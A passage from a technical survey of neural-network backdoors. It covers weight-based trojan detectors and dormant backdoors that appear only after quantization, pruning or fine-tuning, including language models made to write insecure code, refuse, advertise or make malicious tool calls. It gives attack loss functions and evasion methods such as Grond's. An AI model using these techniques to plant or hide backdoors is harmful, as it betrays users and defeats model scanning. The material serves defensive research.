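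The main difficulty is that a network may have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, while the defender rarely has more than a few hundred labelled networks to learn from. Most weight-analysis methods therefore first reduce the weights to a shorter description.

### What a trojan does to the weights

Reese and colleagues describe the idea behind Trojan Signatures, one of the detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested on narrowed triggers. It can work without labelled networks. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each class, which it multiplies by the image's features. In most designs, those features are never negative. If a trigger works on every class, the target's row has to give a high score to triggered images from all of them, so it accumulates positive weights. The scanner adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme sum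 and its nearest neighbour by the full range. Suppose nine sums range from 1 to 2 and the tenth is 4. The gap is 2 and the range is 3, so Q is 0.67. An all-to-all backdoor would probably raise every row's sum and leave no outlier.

Huster and colleagues tested whether trojaned networks might have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. They used ResNet image classifiers (a common design) from TrojAI's round 11 and measured weight size with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average norms of clean and trojaned networks overlapped too much to be useful for detection. But a random forest given the norm of each weight tensor (one block of weights, such as a layer's connections) classified 64% of held-out networks correctly. The norms therefore carry some information about the trojan, but simply flagging networks with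 larger weights doesn't extract it.

### Summary statistics and sequences

The Exness team computed simple summary statistics for each layer's parameters, joined them into one list per network, and trained simple regression models on the lists. Mazeika and colleagues report strong results on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks.

ICSI, a TrojAI team, used a similar approach with more statistics, including the minimum, maximum, mean, spread and asymmetry of the weights, several norms, and the singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The team computed these for whole layers or single channels, then trained classifiers such as random forests on them. The AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of the seven TrojAI rounds from 12 to 18. It was 0.75 in round 13, on object detectors, and 0.72 in the last of three malware rounds.

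TrojAI also scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and a detector that gave every network a 50% chance of being trojaned would score 0.69. The ICSI method scored 0.97 in that last malware round. It ranked the networks better than chance, but its probabilities scored worse than a 50% guess for every network.

The Indiana University Bloomington (IUB) team's detector in the challenge was a deep time-series classifier that read the raw parameters as a sequence, like measurements taken over time. In TrojAI, a team with IUB researchers considered two time-series classifiers, InceptionTime and ROCKET, and applied them to statistics, histograms and singular values extracted from the weights. InceptionTime runs filters of several widths along the sequence in parallel, so it can pick up both short and long patterns. ROCKET uses random filters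 and trains only a linear classifier on their outputs, which makes it much faster.

The order of a network's hidden units is largely arbitrary, and changing it alters the sequence of a layer's weights but not their mean or maximum.

### A linear classifier on selected weights

Huster and colleagues asked whether a plain linear classifier could separate clean from trojaned networks. Theirs is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a trojan as

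p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·θ + b))

where θ is the list of the network's weights, w says how much each weight counts, and b is a constant. All the networks must have the same architecture, so that each position in θ means the same layer.

The detector first chooses which weights to use. It trains a small classifier on each tensor, tests it on several held-out portions of the training networks, and keeps the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best. Without this step, a word-embedding table with 20 million weights could supply most of the selected weights and leave out a normalisation layer with 64, even if the small layer were more informative. Within those tensors, the detector then measures how well each weight alone separates trojaned networks from clean ones, and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.

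Selecting weights this way can easily pick up noise. Suppose that none of ten million weights carried any information about trojans, and that the weights varied independently. With 50 labelled networks, half of them trojaned, the 1,000 weights that best separated the two groups by chance would still have AUROCs of about 0.8 or more, or 0.2 or less. With 250 networks, those cutoffs would move to about 0.64 and 0.36. A detector therefore has to be tested on networks not used in the selection, and more labelled networks make the selection more reliable.

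The other preparation is to subtract a reference model. In most TrojAI rounds, the organisers made the computer vision and language networks by further training a public pretrained network on the task. Subtracting the public weights leaves only the changes from this training. Subtraction helps when combined with normalisation, which divides each tensor by its standard deviation. Without subtraction, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. Subtraction alone shifts every network by the same amount, so it doesn't affect whether a linear classifier can separate clean networks from trojaned ones.

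### Why sorting matters

Take a network with one input x and two hidden units that computes

3·r(2x) + 5·r(−x)

where r leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Its input weights are (2, −1) and its output weights are (3, 5). If the two units swap places, the input weights become (−1, 2) and the output weights (5, 3). The network still computes exactly the same function, but every weight is in a different position. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders.

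Networks that start from different random weights end up with their units in unrelated orders, so the thousandth weight of one network doesn't correspond to the thousandth weight of another. An attacker can also shuffle the units on purpose without changing the network's outputs.

Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the values in each tensor, which gives both versions of the small network the lists (−1, 2) and (3, 5). Sorting keeps every value but loses the connections between them, so the network 5·r(2x) + 3·r(−x) has the same sorted lists even though it computes a different function.

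The table shows the AUROC with and without sorting. The first four rows are for networks from the 2022 challenge, and the last three are for networks from TrojAI's round 11. A vision transformer is an image classifier built on the same design as language models.

| Networks | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
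| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting greatly improves detection for networks trained from random weights and worsens it for the others. Networks that share a pretrained starting point probably keep their units in the same roles, so a weight's position is informative and sorting discards that information. The CIFAR-100 result fits this explanation less well, because the detector was perfect there even without sorting. The trojans in those networks might have shifted most values in a tensor in the same direction, which would be visible at any position. The figures for the challenge networks are averages over repeated tests on about 25 held-out networks, so small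 differences between the figures mean little.

Other detectors ignore the order of the units but keep the connections between them. A team from SRI International designed a neural network whose output stays the same however the units are arranged. In a TrojAI round on detectors of malicious PDF files, it reached an AUROC of 0.80 from raw weights, compared with 0.67 from histograms of the weights. But it needs so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights don't fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes. *DeBUGCN* (Vartak, Hossain and Oates, 2025) treats the units of a layer as the nodes of a graph and the weights as its edges. A graph network then combines the information from each node's neighbours in a way that doesn't depend on the order of the nodes. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TrojAI networks.

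### How far the results carry over

The unsorted version of Huster and colleagues' detector scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on five TrojAI rounds without being tailored to the task. The rounds covered object detection, image classification, question answering and, in two cases, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to act in a simulated environment. The detector did better than every competitor by AUROC or cross-entropy on two of the five rounds, although other teams usually adapted their methods to each round.

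In round 13, however, the AUROC fell to 0.52 because the test networks and triggers differed from the training ones. The cross-entropy was 1.14, so the detector often gave wrong answers with high confidence. The ICSI statistics did somewhat better than this detector, and trigger inversion did best. Trigger inversion examines how the suspect network itself behaves, so it depends less on what other networks look like.

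A detector can still work when only the trigger changes. Huster and colleagues trained 400 clean and trojaned networks from random weights on small pictures of clothing, using a checkerboard pattern or a watermark as the trigger. They trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 without it. When the detector trained on both triggers, 20 networks of one design were enough for an AUROC above 0.95.

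The method needs about 50 labelled networks per architecture, and TrojAI's round 9 had too few. Its 210 training networks covered nine combinations of language task and architecture, or about 23 for each, and many of the nine classifiers did poorly. When the researchers added networks from the much larger test set to the training data, every classifier reached at least 0.6, but the average was still only 0.77.

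Producing 50 labelled networks of the same design to check one model from a repository may cost more than the model is worth to its user. A repository that hosts thousands of models of one popular design could spread that cost across them. It could also use a weight classifier as a quick first check and run the slower trigger inversion only on the networks the classifier flags, as the final TrojAI report suggests. Trigger inversion would then not be run on any trojaned networks that the classifier misses.

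### Writing a backdoor directly into the weights

Attackers can plant a backdoor without training, by editing a finished network. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) describes several such attacks. In the handcrafted backdoor of Hong and colleagues, the attacker uses some clean data to choose a subset of the weights, then changes them so that the target label's score rises when the trigger is present. DFBA, a later attack, needs neither data nor training. It builds a path through the network that uses a single neuron in each layer except the last.

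Editing a few weights among millions would hardly change a layer's mean or spread, although it might change the maximum. A classifier that learned from trojans planted by training could easily miss such an edit. But if the attacker edited a public model and the defender has the original, subtracting the original's weights would leave nonzero values only at the edited weights.

Concentrating a backdoor in a few neurons also makes it easy to remove. Pruning methods look for the neurons that matter most to a backdoor and delete or weaken them. DFBA had a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10, but each of the four pruning methods that Xu and Koffas tried reduced it to below 10%, with little loss of accuracy. DFBA also left the network with only 89.0% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with about 93% to 95% for the other attacks. These results are only for DFBA, and a handcrafted backdoor that used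 more of the network might be harder to prune.

### Grond: spreading the backdoor across the network

Xu and Koffas found that attacks designed to hide their triggers or their inner features still leave prominent neurons behind. They measured how much each channel's output changes when the trigger is added to an image, averaged over clean images. The values were low in a clean network, but in trojaned networks some of the 512 channels they examined had far higher values than the rest. A defender can't make this measurement because it requires the trigger, but pruning and fine-tuning defences effectively target the same channels. Each of the 12 published attacks they tested on CIFAR-10 failed against at least one such defence.

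Their own attack, Grond, tries to avoid prominent channels. Its trigger is a faint pattern, optimised on a separate clean network to push images towards the target label. Since the pattern uses features that networks learn anyway, the backdoor requires smaller changes to the weights. Grond also adds a step to the end of each round of training. It calculates an upper bound σ on how strongly each channel can amplify its input, and resets any channel for which

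σ > mean(σ) + u·std(σ)

where the mean and standard deviation are over the layer and u is a fixed threshold. The reset replaces the channel's weights with the average weights of the layer. One of the pruning defences, CLP, uses the same bound, so the attacker is running a defence on their own network, much as DFST does with its detoxification. Over many rounds, the backdoor spreads out over more neurons.

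The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 before any defence, then its average across four pruning defences and across five fine-tuning defences. Narcissus, the strongest of the 12 older attacks in this comparison, poisons images without changing their labels.

| Attack | No defence | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
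| DFST | 100% | 28.4% | 9.2% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% |

FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that reduces unusually large weights, was the most effective defence against Grond, but the attack still succeeded 80.1% of the time. On traffic signs, FT-SAM reduced the success rate to 71.8%. Xu and Koffas also report that Grond evaded five model-level scanners, including Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and BTI-DBF.

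These results show that Grond is hard to remove, but not that it is hard to detect in the weights. None of the 17 defences was a classifier trained on the weights of labelled networks, like those of Exness or Huster and colleagues. Such a classifier doesn't need a few prominent neurons, because it can add up many small differences. Grond's resets might even help the classifier. Every channel that Grond resets in a layer receives the same average weights, so repeated values could show up in a sorted list unless later training makes them differ. A fair test would train the classifier on about 50 clean and Grond networks and check whether it separates new ones.

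Attackers can, in principle, evade weight classifiers. The evasive trojans paper tries to do this with a randomisation loss, and SGBA tries by clipping extreme weights. Vartak and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows the details of a defence, including theirs, can almost always defeat it.

### Does spare capacity hide a trojan?

Both Reese and colleagues and Huster and colleagues suggest that a trojan is harder to find in a network with far more weights than its task requires. Such a network can spread the trojan over many tiny changes that look like ordinary variation, whereas planting one in a network that needs all its capacity disturbs weights already in use.

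Spreading a trojan over more weights makes it harder to detect, even for a detector that knows exactly which weights to add up. Suppose the trigger has to raise the target's score by 10, and the attacker divides this increase equally among the modified weights, each of which receives an input of 1. Suppose also that each weight varies independently among clean networks with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 weights, each must shift by 0.1, and their sum shifts by ten times its standard deviation. With 10,000 weights, the sum still shifts by 10, but its standard deviation is also 10, so the detector's AUROC falls to about 0.76. With a million weights, the AUROC is 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

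Real networks may not let the attacker divide the work so evenly, and the experimental evidence is thinner. For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, the ICSI team found that detection accuracy fell as the networks grew. The TrojAI report cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this, because larger networks also produce more features, so the classifier needs more training examples. A network's design may also affect how easily its trojans can be detected. In round 9, Huster and colleagues' detector did better on question-answering models built on the smaller ELECTRA and DistilBERT than on RoBERTa. That also fits the conjecture, but these models differ in design as well as size.

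On the 2022 challenge, the detector without sorting scored 0.71 on CIFAR-10 networks and 1.00 on CIFAR-100 networks of the same design. This fits the conjecture, because the harder 100-class task should leave less spare capacity. But a 100-class network also has ten times as many weights in its last layer, which gives a detector more to examine.

Huster and colleagues propose that developers avoid making networks much larger than their task needs, so that a trojan would be more conspicuous. They did not test this, and it would help only a customer who can specify the size of the network. Someone who downloads a finished model could shrink it by pruning or quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits), but Reese and colleagues warn that compression changes the distribution of the weights and can imitate or obscure the patterns used in weight analysis.

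## Backdoors that appear only after quantization, pruning or fine-tuning

People often change a downloaded network before they use it. They may quantize or prune it to fit on a phone, or fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. The resulting network differs from the released file, which is usually all that a repository can scan.

A dormant backdoor exploits this difference. It is inactive in the released network and becomes active when the user quantizes, prunes or fine-tunes the network. Before then, even stamping the correct trigger on images can have no effect. The attacks described so far hide a working backdoor from the scanner. With a dormant backdoor, a clean scan of the released file can be correct, and the user can still end up with a working backdoor.

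### How rounding activates a backdoor

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value in a small set. If the set contains multiples of 0.5, a weight of 0.24 becomes 0 and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.5. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes 0.5, so an attacker can move a weight anywhere in that interval without changing the quantized network.

Suppose a trigger sends an input of 1 through each of four weights, and the network outputs the target label whenever their sum exceeds 1.8. The attacker first plants an ordinary backdoor by setting all four weights to 0.5, for a sum of 2.0, and then lowers each weight to 0.3. The sum falls to 1.2 and the trigger stops working, so the full-precision network is clean. When a user quantizes the network, each 0.3 rounds to 0.5, which restores the sum of 2.0 and the backdoor.

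Quantization formats commonly use 8 bits per weight, which allows 256 values, or 4 bits, which allows 16. With coarser rounding, a wider interval of original weights rounds to each value, so the attacker has more room to change the weights without changing the quantized model.

### From latent backdoors to quantization

Yao and colleagues proposed the latent backdoor in 2019. It targets transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a trained network to a new task. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) describes the backdoor as ineffective in the original network but highly effective in the networks derived from it.

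Several attacks on quantized image classifiers followed in 2021. *Qu-ANTI-zation* describes retraining a network with an extra loss term that penalises the full-precision network for assigning triggered images to the target label, and penalises its quantized copy for not doing so. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was between 9% and 29% at full precision and between 96% and 100% at 4 bits, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. A clean network would assign about 10% of CIFAR-10's test images to any one class, so at full precision the backdoor was fully dormant in some networks and slightly active in others.

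*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a replication on CIFAR-10. An ordinary backdoor had a success rate of 94.9% at full precision. The quantization-activated version was effective only at reduced precision, with a success rate above 90% at 8 bits. The paper also applies the idea to low-rank compression, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones.

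In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Ma and colleagues targeted two standard tools for converting networks to run on phones, TFLite and PyTorch Mobile. The attacker supplies only the full-precision network, and the victim activates the backdoor by converting the network with either tool's default settings.

### Scanning before and after compression

Tian and colleagues tested what scanners make of such networks. In their scenario, a malicious trainer uploads a network and a repository scans it. A developer who trusts the scan then compresses the network for an app and checks only its accuracy. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the trainer minimises

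ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x_tr), y) + ℓ(f̂(x), y) + ℓ(f̂(x_tr), t)

where f is the full network, f̂ is a compressed copy that the trainer makes afresh at every step, x is an image with true label y, x_tr is the same image with the trigger, and t is the target label. The first two terms train the full network to ignore the trigger, and the last two train the compressed copy to obey it.

The same loss works for pruning, which usually deletes the smallest weights. Suppose the trigger now acts through three weights of 0.7 and ten weights of −0.1. The weights sum to 1.1, below the threshold of 1.8, so the trigger does nothing. A user who prunes the ten small weights raises the sum to 2.1 and activates the backdoor.

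Tian and colleagues trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, with a white square as the trigger. Before compression, the networks classified at least 91% of triggered images correctly. After 8-bit quantization, the average attack success rate ranged from 73.9% to 99.9%, though it varied widely between training runs for some designs. After pruning at a rate of 30%, it ranged from 89.5% to 99.4%.

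The attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the developer will do. To cover pruning rates from 30% to 50%, the attacker compresses three copies of the network at each training step, one at each end of the range and one at a random rate in between. The attack's success rate stayed above 89% throughout the range, except for one network, where it was 65% at the lowest rate. Quantization tools use sample images to decide how to round a network's activations. When the developer used photographs of house numbers, unrelated to either task, the average success rate fell to 56.5% for one design but was still 98.9% for another.

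Tian and colleagues also trained the released network to copy a clean network's outputs, to make it harder to detect. The table gives the AUROC of MNTD (the meta-classifier) and Neural Cleanse on these CIFAR-10 networks before and after compression.

| Network | MNTD, pruning | Neural Cleanse, pruning | MNTD, quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.62 → 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.78 | 0.49 → 0.89 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.52 → 1.00 | 0.42 → 1.00 | 0.77 → 0.99 |
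| MobileNet | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.84 | 0.87 → 1.00 |

Scanning the compressed network restores detection in every case. Each AUROC compares only five trojaned networks with ten clean ones, so a single pair in the wrong order changes it by 0.02. The released files were sometimes distinguishable from clean ones, with MNTD reaching an AUROC of 0.87 on the MobileNets built for quantization.

Scanning the deployed form can still fail. When the attacker had trained for a range of pruning rates, Neural Cleanse scored 0.98 and 0.80 on two of the pruned architectures but only 0.18 on VGG-16. Tian and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse on quantized networks, because rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere and Neural Cleanse needs the gradient for its search. A defender might avoid this by loading the rounded weights as floating-point numbers, which keeps the effect of rounding on the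 weights. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) measures how far detection rates fall when existing defences run on quantized models.

MNTD's AUROC was close to 0 on some of the released traffic sign networks, but a defender couldn't safely reverse its scores. Tian and colleagues found that MNTD also gave low scores to clean networks trained for compression, so the reversed scores would flag networks that honest developers had prepared for phones.

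### Language models that misbehave once quantized

Many people have to quantize a large language model to run it on their own computer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) adapted the attack of Ma and colleagues to these models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. In their experiments, quantization replaces the trigger, and the quantized model misbehaves on ordinary requests from anyone.

The attack has three stages. The attacker first trains the model to misbehave, then calculates the interval in which each weight can move without rounding differently, and finally retrains the model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its interval. The quantization methods they attacked divide the weights into blocks and scale each block by its largest weight, s. If a weight w rounds to s·α_j, where α_j is the j-th value on the list, the interval is

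s·(α_{j−1} + α_j)/2 < w < s·(α_j + α_{j+1})/2

If the quantized values are 0, 0.5 and 1 and the scale s is 1, weights in the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 round to 0.5. The attacker leaves the largest weight in each block unchanged so that s stays the same. To attack several quantization methods at once, the attacker keeps each weight within the overlap of its intervals for those methods.

If every weight stays in its interval, the quantized model is the same as the malicious one from the first stage. The method can't guarantee that the intervals leave enough room for the full-precision model to become harmless. Retraining without the intervals removed the bad behaviour from both the full-precision and quantized models.

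A year later, in *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked GGUF, a family of formats used by the popular programs llama.cpp and ollama. The GGUF formats they attacked choose the scale by a search over a whole group of weights. Changing one weight can therefore affect how the others round, so the attacker can't calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing the rounding. Instead, the attack lets most weights move only between their original and rounded values, and holds fixed the weights that most influence the scale. This doesn't guarantee the same rounding, but it preserves enough of it for the attack to work on nine formats at once.

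The table shows three measures. The first is the share of code completions without a known security flaw, so a lower number is worse. The second is the share of answers that refuse a harmless request, and the third is the share that mention McDonald's, which stands in for a planted advertisement. The Llama results are for GGUF, and the ranges cover all the quantization methods the attack targeted.

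| Behaviour | Model | Original | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| Secure code | Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |
| Secure code | Llama 3.1-8B | 71.5% | 100.0% | 11.3–44.4% |
| Refusals | Gemma-2b | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |
| Refusals | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% |
| McDonald's | Gemma-2b | 0% | 0.1% | 65.9–74.7% |
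| McDonald's | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% |

The attacked models wrote more secure code than the originals at full precision, so a user comparing security scores would have had a reason to prefer them. General benchmark scores changed little after most kinds of quantization, so they wouldn't have helped much. In another GGUF test, four small safety-trained models complied with at most 14.7% of harmful requests at full precision, and with 75.0% to 93.7% after 4-bit quantization.

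Converting a model to GGUF takes more computation than simpler quantization methods, so volunteers often do it once and upload the result for everyone. An honest volunteer can spread the malicious version without knowing it. Switching to another quantization method doesn't reliably protect the user. When Egashira and colleagues tested their attack on HQQ and GPTQ, the quantized models still wrote insecure code, although the attack failed to plant the advertisement.

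*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) presents a practical attack on the pruning of language models. *AGENTQ* (2026) covers agents, language models that can call software tools. In its example, an agent receives a harmless request to calculate the return on an investment. In 16-bit precision, the agent made the legitimate tool call in all ten runs and never made the attacker's call. When loaded from the same file in a 4-bit format, it made both calls in all ten runs.

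The AgentQ experiments also show how a test of the quantized model can miss the backdoor. The benchmark gave the agent a separate list of tools for each task, and the attacker's tool was never listed, so the agent could not make the malicious call. A company's system would more likely list all its tools every time, which would make the call possible.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that users load on top of a model they already trust. The attacker doesn't change the trusted model or know how the user will quantize it. Scanning the trusted model in every format would find nothing, because the malicious weights are in the adapter.

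### Adding noise before quantizing

A user can disrupt the attacker's rounding by adding small random numbers to the weights before quantizing them. In the example with four weights of 0.3, suppose the user randomly raises or lowers each one by 0.1. A weight raised to 0.4 still rounds to 0.5, but one lowered to 0.2 rounds to 0. The sum exceeds 1.8 only if all four weights are raised, which has a one in 16 chance of happening.

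Egashira and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a Phi-2 model that writes insecure code once quantized, then quantized it to 8 bits. Without noise, 18.5% of the quantized model's code was secure. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised this to 97.5% and left the model's coding ability intact. A tenth of that noise raised the share only to 32.6%, and ten times as much nearly destroyed the model's ability to code.

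The right amount of noise differs between models. In the GGUF tests, Llama 3.1-8B needed a standard deviation of only 0.0001 and began to lose ability at 0.001, the level that worked best for a smaller Qwen model. Egashira and colleagues found these levels by trial and error and had no rule for predicting them. They tested the defence against attacks that did not anticipate the noise, so it is unclear how well it would hold against an attacker who trained the quantized model to survive it.

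Two defences try to repair the model instead. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts differences between sets of weights to remove a behaviour. *ReQOR* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's inner workings on harmless requests before and after quantization, then corrects the changes. The defender doesn't have to know whether the model has a backdoor or what the backdoor does.

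### Fine-tuning as the trigger

Fine-tuning is harder for an attacker to plan for than rounding, because the user chooses the data. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, handle this with meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will behave after further training. Their attack, FAB, minimises

λ₁·KL(θ, θ_r) + λ₂·ℓ_bad(ft(θ)) + λ₃·ℓ_bad(θ + ε)

where θ is the model to be released and θ_r is a harmless reference model. KL measures how much their predictions differ, ft(θ) is the model after a short simulated fine-tuning run, ε is random noise in the weights, and ℓ_bad is small when a model shows the planted behaviour. The λ's are weights.

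The first term keeps the released model harmless. The second makes the bad behaviour appear after simulated fine-tuning. The third makes it appear after random changes too, which helps the attack work under kinds of fine-tuning that the attacker didn't simulate. Removing the third term cut the success rate by more than half on average, and using the third without the second didn't work at all.

Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the attacked models on four public datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), CodeAlpaca (programming), OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) and PubMedQA (medical questions). The first two rows of the table give the share of answers that mention McDonald's. The last two give the share of harmful requests answered by an attacked model and by its original version.

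| Model | Before | Alpaca | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, advertising | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Phi-2, advertising | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmful answers | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, original | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

The advertising never appeared after training on Alpaca, probably because the dataset's ordinary answers to general requests train the model not to advertise. A third behaviour, refusing harmless requests, was also harder to activate and reached about 25% at most, after training on mathematics.

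Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to the user's fine-tuning choices, but its success varied widely in their own tests. After training on PubMedQA with their standard settings, Llama 3.2-1B mentioned McDonald's in 43.6% of answers, averaged over five runs. The share was below 5% with three other learning rates, 8.8% when the user trained a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model, and 0.4% with a different optimiser. This may not matter to an attacker who publishes a popular model, since the attack has to work for only some of its users.

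The attack also lowered some benchmark scores. Phi-2's score on a set of science questions fell from 76.3 to 66.5, although an attacker could hide such a loss by making the model unusually good at something else. Gloaguen and colleagues built a version of Llama 3.2-3B that scored higher than the ordinary one on a test of Galician and, after training on medical questions, mentioned McDonald's in 92.3% of its answers. They tested only models with up to three billion parameters because simulating fine-tuning at every step takes a lot of computation, a limit that the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes.

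The basic defence is to test the model after fine-tuning, including on tasks it wasn't fine-tuned for. Someone who checks only whether a medical model answers medical questions correctly may never notice the advertising. The bad behaviour emerged within a few hundred training steps, so the user can look for it early.

Quantizing the model or adding random noise to its weights is a quicker check because neither needs any fine-tuning. The advertising version of Llama 3.2-1B mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of answers at 16 bits and 0.4% at 8 bits, but in 91.8% at 4 bits. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised the share to 99.1%. Noise disables a backdoor that depends on exact rounding but activates one built to appear after fine-tuning, so a user who adds noise before quantizing should test the resulting model rather than assume it is safe.

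These checks are easy when the model misbehaves on ordinary requests, but Gloaguen and colleagues also planted a dormant backdoor that needs a keyword. After fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca, the model mentioned McDonald's in 68.1% of answers to prompts containing the word "sudo" and in 0.1% of answers to other prompts. A user who doesn't know the keyword would have to search for it in the fine-tuned model, which is as hard as finding any other trigger in a language model.

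### The cost of checking every form

A user who has settled on the final form of a model needs to scan only that form, but a repository that wants to vouch for a released file has to consider everything its users might do with it. Egashira and colleagues attacked nine GGUF formats and three simpler quantization methods, which together give 12 quantized versions of one model. If each scan takes an hour, checking these and the released file takes 13 hours. Pruning adds more versions to scan, since the user can choose any pruning rate.

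A backdoor that targets all nine GGUF formats is easier for a repository to catch, because scanning any one of them could reveal it. A backdoor that targets a single format reaches fewer victims, but a repository might have to scan every format to find it. Meta-classifiers could reduce this work in some cases. Tian and colleagues trained 4,096 uncompressed shadow models for each design and dataset, and the resulting classifiers still worked well on compressed networks.

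The repository can't fully check the effects of fine-tuning in advance, because it doesn't have its users' data. It could fine-tune the model on a public dataset and scan the result, but the result depends on the dataset. Both advertising models in the table would have passed if it had chosen Alpaca, a popular general-purpose dataset. Testing with several very different datasets would have given it a better chance of catching them, but would have required a training run and a scan for each.

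The user who does the fine-tuning has the right data but may have trouble interpreting the result. The original, untampered Llama 3.2-3B answered 4.4% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca and 42.7% afterwards. A user who sees a similar rise in a downloaded model can't tell from that alone whether someone planted a backdoor. Fine-tuning a trusted copy of the same model on the same data would give a fair comparison, but it doubles the training compute and is possible only if a trusted copy exists.

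## Scanning large language models

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A scanner cannot change a token gradually, as it can the brightness of a pixel. The trigger can also be a long phrase, a topic or a writing style, and the attacker's target is free text instead of one label out of ten.

### Why trigger inversion struggles with text

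Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, work out what trigger inversion would involve for such a model. The scanner would have to find a trigger b and a target text a that minimise

−Σ log P(a | x + b)

over a set of clean prompts x, where x + b is a prompt with the trigger added and P is the probability the model gives to the text a. Neural Cleanse handles an unknown target by running one search per label. A model with a 32,000-token vocabulary can write about 3 × 10³¹ different texts of seven tokens, so a scanner can't run one search for each.

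Finding the trigger would be hard even if the scanner knew the target. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and a small step from one token usually doesn't reach another. The trigger also has to work on every prompt and produce all the target's tokens in order, and one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the target together. They planted a backdoor with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model and ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target give 0.1.

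The antlers problem also occurs in text. Some words push a model towards an output for ordinary reasons, as "wonderful" pushes a film review classifier towards "positive", and a search can mistake them for a trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li et al., 2025) therefore uses a few clean examples of the suspected target class, and reports a backdoor only if a candidate trigger causes many errors with unusually high confidence.

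Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, replace the gradient with a second language model, which generates candidate triggers and revises them based on the suspect model's responses. The first candidates come from the poisoned training data, which someone scanning a downloaded model doesn't have. They tested the method only on BERT text classifiers, which have a short list of possible labels.

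### BAIT: searching for the output

BAIT, Shen and colleagues' scanner, looks for the target instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so poisoned training examples teach it to produce the target after the trigger, and also to follow each token of the target with the next. If the target text never occurs in clean training data, the model is likely to complete it from its opening, even without the trigger.

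Shen and colleagues express this as an approximate lower bound on Q(t), the average probability of the target's t-th token when the defender takes any prompt and supplies the target's earlier tokens:

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / (ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1))

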